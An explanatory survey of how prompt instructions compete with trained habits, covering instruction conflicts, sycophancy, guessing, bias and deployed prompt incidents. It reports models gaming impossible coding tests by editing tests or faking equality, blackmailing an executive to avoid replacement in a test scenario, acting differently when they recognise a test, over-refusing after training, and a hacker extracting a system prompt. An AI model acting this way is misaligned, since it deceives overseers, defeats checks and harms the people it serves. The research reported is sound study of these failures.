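The more rules a prompt contains, the more likely it is that two of them conflict. For example, a shop's system prompt might say "Keep every answer under 50 words", and someone might later add "List every delivery option with its price". If there are 15 options, no answer can follow both rules. The company Deccan AI tested prompts with contradictions and found that GPT-5.2 scored about 70% whether or not the instructions conflicted, because it pointed out the conflict and proposed a way forward. Gemini 3.0 Pro fell from 78.6% on prompts whose instructions were in tension to 44.8% on contradictory ones. It more often tried to follow both instructions without mentioning the conflict, and fully followed neither.

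Contradictions don't always cause harm. In McMillan's experiment, adding a second file that told Claude Code not to put such comments inside functions had no detectable effect on whether it followed the "// @tracked" rule. But a developer can't count on the model to follow the intended rule, so the remedy is to decide which rule matters more and delete or qualify the other.

**System prompt against user.** The shop's system prompt may also conflict with a customer's request, as when the prompt is "Reply only in English" and the customer writes "Please answer in French". Model developers have a convention for such cases called the instruction hierarchy, under which system instructions outrank those from users. Models have to be trained to follow it, since they receive both as one sequence of tokens. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to follow user instructions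 that are compatible with the system prompt and disregard those that aren't.

*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether six models follow the system prompt when the user contradicts it. The study combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". Each rule in a pair appeared in the system prompt in half the cases, for a total of 1,200 cases. The models followed a rule 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one given. When the two rules conflicted, they followed only the system prompt's rule in 10% to 46% of answers on average. They seldom pointed out the conflict, and they often favoured one kind of rule whether it came from the system prompt or the user.

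Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system prompt raised GPT-4o's rate on the simpler prompts from 47% to 64%. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that stating the instruction hierarchy in the prompt made little difference in IHEval, a 2025 test.

Training has since brought larger gains. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, used reinforcement learning to teach GPT-5-Mini the hierarchy, and its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The tests include attempts to get around the system prompt, so its score on ordinary formatting conflicts could be different. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, warn that a high overall score can hide weaknesses on particular kinds of instruction. They found that wording a rule more firmly helped only some models.

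A model that applied the hierarchy perfectly might still serve the shop badly if the owner would have been happy for it to answer in French. Writing the instruction as "Reply in English unless the customer asks for another language" removes the conflict without relying on the model's training.

An instruction can also defeat the evident purpose of a task. Suppose the shop's prompt includes the instruction "Answer product questions with yes or no", and a customer asks whether a heater is safe in a bathroom. If only some models of the heater are safe there, either answer could mislead the customer. The hierarchy doesn't resolve this conflict, because the company wants answers to be both short and correct. Kutomanov's review cites a 2026 experiment in which a rule about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93% to 27%.

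Training can make this worse if it rewards only the rules that a program can check. Goldstein and colleagues found that such training often led models to follow the rules but do the task itself worse. Their own training data bases most of the reward on the document's content, which greatly reduced the problem. By contrast, the optimized prompts that broke Han and Kim's JSON rule did improve the answers.

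It isn't always clear what to count as a failure. When Arize asked GPT-5.5 to include thousands of specified words in one report, the model sometimes stopped and replied that it could not include them all and still write a coherent report. Arize counted this as a failure, but a manager who had asked for a readable report might prefer that reply.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) reports that existing training sets cover conflicts between two rules and between a rule and a task, but not between two instructions that ask for different tasks. According to the paper, current models handle this last kind of conflict poorly.

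### Adding a corrective line to a long prompt

Deleting the prompt line that seems to cause an error may not fix it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a model judge that checked AI-written clinical notes and often overlooked missing information. Its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors", which looked like the cause. With that line, the judge scored 0.518 at telling complete notes from incomplete ones, where 0.5 is chance. Deleting the line left the score at 0.505, while replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised the score to 0.556. The same judge scored 0.89 on errors in text that was present, so most of the weakness remained even with the new instruction.

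Adding a corrective instruction can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026), adding a rule about uncertainty lowered accuracy on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions from 92.3% to 89.3%.

Developers can reduce these risks by attaching a rule to the part of the answer it concerns and by looking for older lines in the prompt that contradict it. In a long conversation, their software can repeat the rule near the end of the input. If a program can check whether an answer follows the rule, it can reject a bad answer and ask for another. Errors that come from trained habits may persist despite these measures.

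Testing is difficult because the benefit of a new line is easier to measure than the harm it does. In the example of the 21st rule, the error that the rule targets falls from 5% of answers to 1%, and a test with about 300 answers from each prompt has an 80% chance of detecting that change. The share of answers without any error rises only from 78% to 81%, and a test needs about 2,400 answers from each prompt to have the same chance of detecting it. A developer who runs only the smaller test can find that every new line reduces its target error and miss that the prompt as a whole is getting worse.

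## Tests of instructions against habits learned in training

A model may keep making an error even when its prompt contains the right rule and nothing that conflicts with it. The cause may be a habit learned in post-training, such as agreeing with users or guessing at answers. To judge how well an instruction counters a habit, we need to know how often the habit occurs with and without the instruction, and how much useful behaviour the instruction suppresses.

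Four experiments come close to testing instructions against habits learned in training. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged a model's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and tested an instruction not to change an answer without a reason. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked models for texts that present one drug as two, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. They then told the models they could refuse, and added a hint to recall how the two names are related. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, asked questions about little-known facts with and without an instruction to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, and compared looser and stricter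 prompts, all of which banned changes to the tests.

| Habit | Model | Without the instruction (or looser prompt) | With it (or stricter prompt) | Effect on useful behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a right answer when challenged | Qwen3 4B | 7.9% | 7.3% | Corrected 13.4% of wrong answers before, 14.2% after |
| Writing the false text about a drug | GPT-4o | 100% | 6% or less | – |
| Writing the false text about a drug | GPT-4o mini | 100% | 38% | – |
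| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | GPT-5 mini | 53% | 22% | Kept 47% of right answers |
| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44% | 33% | Kept 84% of right answers |
| Gaming the tests, single-file problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | No significant loss on solvable problems |
| Gaming the tests, single-file problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% | No significant loss on solvable problems |
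| Gaming the tests, multi-file projects | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | – |
| Gaming the tests, multi-file projects | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% | – |

The effects of these instructions range from almost none to almost complete success, sometimes for the same model and habit. Most of the models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too agreeable. Lee's instruction against sycophancy had no measurable effect, perhaps because it left open whether the user's doubt counted as a reason to change the answer. The limit on reply length mattered more, and Lee tested the instruction with a limit of 96 tokens, which often cut off the model's reasoning. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and no such instruction, Qwen3 4B abandoned 13.6% of its right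 answers but corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones, so the user's doubt made it more accurate overall.

If a is the share of questions that the model gets right at first, k the share of right answers it abandons and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, the challenge changes its accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak.

Here a was 66%, which gives a gain of 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 ≈ 5.7 percentage points. An instruction that made the model half as likely to change any answer would halve this gain. But a model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers it could lose for every wrong one it could correct. An instruction to stand firm is therefore more useful on questions the model usually gets right.

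Training against sycophancy can have the same drawback. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its right answers under pressure. On a fact-checking test, it gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers after seeing real evidence 49 to 54 points less often. The researchers found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours. Lee also found a signal common to both when the token limit cut replies short, but not when the model could finish its reasoning, so the trade-off may be partly avoidable.

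An instruction that simply forbids sycophancy has unpredictable effects. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions from debate websites and added a hint at the answer, such as "It is probably not the case." They measured sycophancy as

S = log₁₀(P(yes | hint towards yes) / P(yes | hint towards no)).

A model that ignores the hints scores 0, and one that says yes 60% of the time after one hint and 30% after the other scores log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30. The instruction "Do not be sycophantic", with a sentence telling the model to disregard the user's premise, lowered the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not to zero. It made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and made Claude Haiku 4.5 disagree with users more than before. It helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when the models were most sycophantic.

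A longer prompt worked better. It contained ten worked examples in which the model considers what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and it asked for the same steps on each new question. When the user sounded certain, the score of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 1.40 to 0.02. This means that the model had said yes 25 times as often after a hint towards yes as after a hint towards no, and the longer prompt reduced that ratio to 1.05. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the short instruction, because models had to answer it with a single token but could reason first with the longer prompt. The longer prompt also made Claude Haiku 4.5 over-correct further, moving its average score from −0.06 to about −0.23. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence, but the researchers tested no other model for this.

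The clearest case of over-correction is in Christian and Mazor's *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave models both sides' full accounts of 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about cleaning, and changed only which account belonged to the user. On average, GPT-4.1's score for siding with a party was 9.3 points higher when that party was the user. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities, and each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. After an instruction not to be sycophantic or biased in the user's favour, the score was 5.9 points lower when the party was the user. Other instructions, such as to ignore which side was the user's, weakened the preference for the user but did not remove it. Qwen2.5 7B strongly favoured the user under every instruction.

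Prompts can still be worth using where training is not an option. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), user pressure lowered the accuracy of three models by 34 to 45 percentage points. A prompt recovered 14 to 21 points, while the paper's own training method recovered 32 to 46. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help and sometimes made them less accurate. That seems to conflict with Lee's finding about longer replies, but Lee's user only expressed doubt, whereas a user who suggests a wrong answer gives the model something to build its reasoning on.

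### Guessing when the answer is unknown

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that training and grading reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so a developer who trains or selects models on such scores will get models that guess.

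An instruction to abstain counters this habit, but it also suppresses right answers. On 1,000 questions like those that Zong and colleagues used, GPT-5 mini would give about 453 right and 517 wrong answers without the instruction, and about 226 right and 64 wrong answers with it. The instruction thus prevents about two wrong answers for every right one lost. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it prevents fewer wrong answers (215) but also loses fewer right ones (80). Llama 3 8B, an older small model, answered only 0.2% of the questions when it had permission to abstain.

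Part of the problem is that the instruction doesn't define "uncertain". Zong and colleagues therefore wrote a longer prompt that asks the model to state its confidence, lists principles such as not making assumptions without evidence, and assigns points to each response. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. The points exist only in the text of the prompt. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This exceeds 0.4 only when p is above 0.7, so the points imply a definite threshold for answering.

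With this prompt, GPT-5 mini kept 81% of its right answers instead of 47%, but 36% of the answers it gave were wrong. A model that judged its own chances accurately and applied the threshold would have been wrong on at most 30% of the questions it answered. When software instead discarded the answers in which GPT-5 mini stated the lowest confidence, and kept the same number as the prompt did, 32% were wrong. With the other two models, the prompt did better than the software.

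Instructions to abstain may do less harm on questions that can't be answered from the information given. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that a system prompt made models abstain more often without making their abstentions significantly less accurate. It also found that reasoning models were worse at abstaining than standard ones, and its researchers doubt that a prompt can correct the underlying weakness.

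Current models vary widely in how often they guess. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not answer correctly; the rest are partial answers or abstentions. In the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the rate is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. The figure for Claude is calculated from its other results. It answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong) of 67, so it gets 12% wrong, and 12/21 ≈ 57%.

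A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors, because a model that knows a lot has few questions left to get wrong. Another model that answered 50% of the questions correctly and only 2% wrongly would have a rate of 4%. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Claude Fable 5.2 is the better choice, scoring 67 against 48 when the percentage of wrong answers is subtracted from the percentage of right ones. If each wrong answer does five times as much harm, the cautious model is better (40 against 19). The contrast between 4% and 57% among leading models suggests that the habit depends on how developers train a model and is not an inevitable result of missing knowledge.

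### Gaming the tests in programming tasks

*ImpossibleBench* uses 103 single-file programming problems and 349 repairs to real multi-file projects. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests so that no correct program could pass them, for example by requiring a function to return both 4 and 5 for the same input. Any program that passes must violate the specification, so the researchers count every pass as cheating.

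The looser prompts told the model to implement the function as specified, and one of them also told it to pass all the tests. The strictest prompt told it to look for flawed tests, to stop and explain if it found one, and not to tailor its code to the tests. The prompt made a difference of 91 percentage points for GPT-5 on the single-file problems but only 12 on the multi-file projects. A flawed test may be harder to notice in a large project, and the instruction to stop has no effect if the model overlooks the flaw.

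However, GPT-5 seems able to notice most of the flawed tests. When Zhong and colleagues gave models a phrase they could submit to end the task and call for a human, the cheating rate on the multi-file projects fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3. The option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. In the original setup, the prompt told the model to stop, but the software returned each failed submission for another attempt. The new option removed that conflict and only slightly reduced performance on ordinary tasks.

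Misunderstanding can't explain all of the cheating. On the multi-file projects, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, although the prompt forbade this in capital letters. GPT-5 used a wider range of methods, some of which didn't break that rule. In one case, it created a type of object that counted as equal to any string, so that two contradictory tests both passed.

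Restricting access to the tests prevented cheating more reliably than any wording of the instructions. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped models from editing the tests, although they could still write code that detected a test and returned the expected answer.

### Social bias

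Christian and Mazor also tested 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied only the person's race and gender, and compared each decision with one made without information about either. The table shows the average difference between the two decisions, measured as the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no".

| Instruction | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
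| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a redacted version that follows the full one | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the decisions further from those the model made without knowing the applicant's race or gender. Even so, the instructions mostly reduced the average differences between groups. This is possible because some of the instructions made the models more likely to say yes to everyone. If a model approves nearly all loans, it treats the groups similarly, but many applicants get a different decision than they would have if the model hadn't known their race or gender. The instructions could also reverse a bias. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default but favoured women when told to decide as if it did not know the applicant's gender.

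Removing the information works better than telling the model to ignore it. Christian and Mazor gave each model the answer that a copy of itself had produced from a redacted description. The models mostly adopted that answer, and no statistically significant bias for or against any group remained. Software can also withhold the information by sending the model only the redacted description.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) found in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that anti-bias instructions can appear to work in a simple test but fail in a more realistic one. With such instructions, leading models of the time showed almost no bias when they judged résumés with little other context. When the researchers kept the instructions but added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the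 difference in interview rates between groups reached 12 percentage points, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men.

Deleting names from a résumé may not solve this either, because a model can infer race from details such as membership in the alumni network of a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the model's hidden states. They found the direction that corresponds to race or gender and set every résumé's position along it to the midpoint between the groups. This kept the differences below 2.5 points, but it requires access to the model's internals, which companies don't have when they use a commercial model through an online service.

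### Harmful acts under pressure to reach a goal

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would harm people to reach a goal or avoid replacement. In one scenario, a model handled email for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair. Explicit instructions against such acts made them less common but did not end them.

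A prohibition that names the act is hard to misunderstand, so the remaining cases are fairly good evidence that another tendency outweighed the instruction. But the researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so the results are a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary use.

### How training creates competing tendencies

A common explanation for these habits is that post-training rewards several things at once. People who rate answers may prefer correct answers, but they may also prefer ones that agree with them. Programming tasks reward code that passes the tests, which usually but not always meets the specification. The model acquires several tendencies, and an instruction changes which one prevails in a given context without removing the others from the weights.

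*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) provides direct evidence that post-training strengthens the tendency to agree. It tested saved versions of four open models from different stages of training on 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat. One of the models, OLMo 3.1 32B, became 19 percentage points more likely to agree that an option was the better choice when the user said they had settled on it. This effect grew to 42 points after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Post-training also made all four models agree more with a tentative user ("Luna is the better choice, maybe?") than with a confident one ("Luna is the better choice, right?"), by 10 to 28 points, which none of them had done reliably before.

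If the balance between tendencies comes from the rewards, developers should be able to change it by rewarding each wanted behaviour separately. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) trained five models with separate rewards for resisting pressure, using the supplied context, keeping a consistent position, not simply agreeing, and being factually correct. Sycophancy fell in all five models, including under a kind of pressure that the training had not covered. Their ablations indicate that each reward controls a separate aspect of the behaviour.

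Competition between tendencies could also explain why an instruction works in one context and fails in another, since it may outweigh a weak habit but not a strong one. However, an instruction doesn't change the odds of a behavior by the same factor in every context. Between the looser and stricter prompts, GPT-5's average odds of cheating fell by a factor of about 1,100 on the single-file problems but only about 1.7 on the multi-file projects. These factors are rough because they come from averages over tasks, but they differ too much to reflect a single fixed factor.

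Some habits come from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues argued that models make more mistakes when the correct output is improbable text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found this pattern in six models, including o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. One of the four tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The rule is equally simple for every sentence, but the models decoded probable sentences more accurately than improbable ones. Although o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tests, its accuracy still depended on how probable the output was.

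Telling the model to decode the text accurately would add nothing, because the task already requires accuracy. A prompt that makes the model write out each letter might help by changing how it does the task, as requests for step-by-step reasoning did with older models.

### Telling a habit from a misunderstanding

Some unwanted behaviour nearly disappears after a clear instruction, which suggests that the model was already capable of the right behaviour but had misinterpreted the request. GPT-4o, for example, could match generic and brand drug names almost perfectly, yet it wrote all 50 of the false texts when the prompt gave no sign that refusing was acceptable. When Chen and colleagues told it that it could refuse, it refused 62% of the requests, and 94% when they also gave the hint about the drug names.

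The hint would be hard for developers to use because they would have to know in advance which fact each false request gets wrong. Training had a broader effect. After training on 300 examples, GPT-4o mini refused all 100 false requests about cancer drugs, which the training had not covered, compared with 12 before. But it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests. An instruction and further training can both reduce a habit, but both should be tested for unnecessary refusals.

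If a misunderstanding causes the behaviour, a clear instruction or an acceptable alternative should nearly end it, the improvement should carry over to other contexts, and useful behaviour should hardly suffer. GPT-5's response to the option of calling for a human fits this pattern, at least within the programming tasks. The results of the anti-bias instructions don't, because the instructions failed when the researchers added ordinary details about the company. Llama 3 8B's results don't fit either, since the instruction to admit uncertainty made it decline to answer almost every question. This looks like a general shift towards abstaining, with little relation to which questions the model could have answered correctly.

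Researchers can also test what effect an instruction or answer option has. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) takes true-or-false questions with "Unknown" as a third option and replaces that word with an irrelevant one, "Triangular" or "Cerulean". If a model chooses the irrelevant word about as often as it chose "Unknown", it is responding to the presence of a third option, and its abstentions are weak evidence that it was uncertain.

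Training can also remove a habit for one phrasing but not for others. Parikh asked 106 models about the same personal decisions in several ways. Older models tended to agree slightly more when the user ended with "right?" than when the user asked a neutral question, while many newer ones agreed less. Claude Fable 5, for example, was 32 percentage points less likely to agree. But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models became more likely to agree, by 24 points on average. GPT-5.6 Luna was 28 points less likely to agree when the user ended with "right?" but 48 points more likely when the user stated the choice first. Both phrasings reveal what the user wants, so the newer models apparently resist a particular phrasing more than they resist the user's influence.

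A fixed test that uses "right?" would therefore make these models seem no longer sycophantic. Parikh recommends using new phrasings with each release. The measured effect also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. When Parikh asked "Should I go with Luna?" instead of "Is Luna the better choice?", the average effect of adding "right?" changed from −7 to −17 points, mainly because the models agreed with the new neutral question more often. Before concluding that an instruction has made a model too disagreeable, a developer should check that the result holds with a different neutral question.

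A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed much more often when its written reasoning treated the situation as real than when it described the situation as a test. This is only a correlation, since the way a run began could have affected both what the model wrote about the situation and what it did. The résumé results are also ambiguous, because a bare résumé with an anti-bias instruction looks much like a test of bias. The added details might have made the models less likely to recognise a test, or they might have changed the decision in some other way.

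Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the task the same and varying only the signs that it is a test, such as invented company names or a mention of evaluation. Reading the model's reasoning is not enough, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral justifications for biased decisions. Developers can also compare test results with a sample of real conversations, where the model has less reason to treat the situation as artificial.

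## Deployed systems: what happened when companies changed the prompt

Companies that run chatbots and coding agents see how their prompts work in many real conversations, and they sometimes publish accounts of what went wrong. These accounts can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, but they rarely isolate the effect of a prompt, because a company usually changes several things at once during an incident.

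### Goblins in ChatGPT and Codex

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was strangely overfamiliar. OpenAI searched the model's answers for verbal habits, and included the words "goblin" and "gremlin" in the search because a safety researcher had come across a few uses of them. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The model used the creatures in metaphors, which did not seem alarming at the time.

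A bigger rise came with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI checked which conversations the words came from. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added its own system prompt. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest.

The parts of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI quotes call for a playful mentor who appreciates the strangeness of the world, but they don't mention creatures. People who chose this personality may also have talked about fantasy games more than other users, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI also found a cause in training. It had used a reward to encourage the Nerdy style, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without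 those words.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of the creatures also grew in samples without it, by nearly the same proportion from a lower starting level. OpenAI attributes this to later training that reused some of the model's own answers as examples, which taught the model to use the words whatever the prompt. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and also of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

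OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and GPT-5.4's mentions of goblins fell. If the users who had chosen that personality then saw goblins only as often as everyone else, total mentions would have fallen by about two thirds. To deal with the remaining mentions, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes to training were the repair because they affected what later models would learn.

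The repair came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. When employees noticed this in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the company added a line to the developer prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* quotes the line, which appears twice in the prompt and bans "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they are clearly relevant to the user's request.

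A patch like this works only in the product whose prompt contains it. Gizmodo also describes a Google employee whose agents ran on GPT-5.5 in different software, and at least one used "goblin" several times in a day. An OpenAI employee who works on Codex confirmed that this kind of behaviour was one reason for the ban.

OpenAI gives no figure for how well the ban worked. It published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so anyone could run the same tasks with and without it and count the mentions of creatures. The result is hard to predict because the bans in Rana's experiment worked well against likely words but not against rare ones. The April account also has no results for a model trained after the repair.

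### A word limit in Claude Code

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April 2026, wrote at greater length than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, this made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. Anthropic tried to reduce the length through training, product changes and a new instruction in Claude Code's system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Tool calls are the model's requests for the surrounding software to do something, such as open a file or run a test, so the first limit applied to what the model wrote while it worked.

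Anthropic tested the change for several weeks, found no regressions and released it with the new model. It then investigated complaints about Claude Code's quality and ran ablations on a broader set of evaluations. On one of these evaluations, the line lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April, four days after its release.

Anthropic's account leaves out how many evaluations it ran and how much their scores vary by chance. A single 3% drop among many evaluations could be luck, although this is less likely when it appears in two models. The first tests could also have missed a real loss of this size. If a new line in the prompt lowers a model's completion rate on coding tasks from 70% to 67%, a tester needs about 3,800 runs with each prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, or fewer if both prompts are tested on the same tasks.

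Anthropic doesn't explain why a word limit would make code worse. The model may rely on its own notes between edits, and 25 words may not be enough to explain why a test failed. But these models also reason separately before they act, and the limit didn't apply to that reasoning. The request for brevity may instead have led the model to check its work less. The prompt allowed more detail when a task needed it, but only in the final response.

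Anthropic had added the line because of Opus 4.7's verbosity, but it also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In Claude's chat product, Anthropic addressed verbosity without a numerical limit. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, quotes a new instruction to keep responses "focused and concise". A softer instruction leaves more room for a long answer where one is needed, but Anthropic has published no comparison of the two.

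We can't tell from users' complaints how much harm the word limit did, because many of them came before it. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code on 4 March and reversed the change on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The word limit came after both, on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so people who switched to that model had never used it in Claude Code without the limit.

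InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes a user who reported that brevity instructions were still in the prompt after the announced withdrawal. The user wrote a script to counteract them, and the output improved. InfoQ takes this as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but it is weak evidence about the word limit because the script targeted five kinds of failure at once, including some that the user attributed to training and to another instruction.

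### Sycophancy in GPT-4o, April 2025

In the goblin case, OpenAI used a prompt to suppress a habit that it could not yet remove from the weights. It had done something similar a year earlier, when it could also go back to an older model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it was clear that the new version tried too hard to please users, including by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

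OpenAI attributes the sycophancy mainly to training. The update included a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, had put more emphasis on the prompt. He wrote after the first fix that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects", for which the company had found an "antidote" (Willison, 2025). A leaked copy of the original prompt included an instruction to "adapt to the user's tone and preference" over the course of a conversation. The copy came from a hacker who claimed to have tricked the model into revealing it (Fortune, 2025).

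Both explanations may be partly right. Training could have strengthened the model's tendency to please, and an instruction to match the user could have brought it out more often. The published evidence doesn't show how much each contributed. The new prompt was in use with the new weights for a day or two at most, and OpenAI released no measurements of sycophancy before and after the change. OpenAI then restored the old model, which suggests that it did not consider the prompt a sufficient fix.

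The tests before the release had given little warning. The scores on OpenAI's own evaluations looked good, and people seemed to like the new model in a small A/B test, a controlled experiment that compares versions on real users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process. An A/B test can show whether a change increases approval, but it can't reveal sycophancy if sycophancy also increases approval.

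### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot" that had been active for 16 hours. According to a further statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update had brought back old instructions about how to interpret users' posts.

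xAI ran ablations to find out which instructions mattered. Its statement, which Willison (2025) reproduces, identifies three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and a third to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. xAI concluded that these lines led Grok to put engaging answers ahead of its core values, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

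None of the lines calls for antisemitism, and the instruction to match a post's tone is harmless when the post is friendly. Testing with only ordinary posts might have revealed nothing wrong. The effect of such an instruction depends on what other people have written, so it is hard to define a single effect size for it.

xAI also stressed that the cause was independent of the language model. That is true in the sense that the weights had not changed, but the weights still determined how Grok responded to the old instructions, and another model might have refused to join in. There is also a competing explanation, or perhaps an additional one. PolitiFact reports, citing The Verge, that xAI had changed Grok's public system prompt over the preceding holiday weekend. The new version told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims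 which are politically incorrect". xAI published no figures for how often Grok produced hateful replies with and without each line, so outsiders can't tell how much any of these instructions contributed.

If xAI's account is right, the return of the old instructions caused the failure, so deleting them removed the cause. The ban on goblins left the cause of the habit in place.

### Removing rules for newer models

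A prompt that gains a line after every incident also accumulates lines that are no longer needed. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, which hint that somebody once did something foolish. He suggests that they can often be read as lists of what the model used to do wrong.

In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it had cut over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. For example, the old prompt told the model to write no comments in code by default and never to write one longer than a line, while the new one tells it to match the surrounding code's naming, phrasing and comment density.

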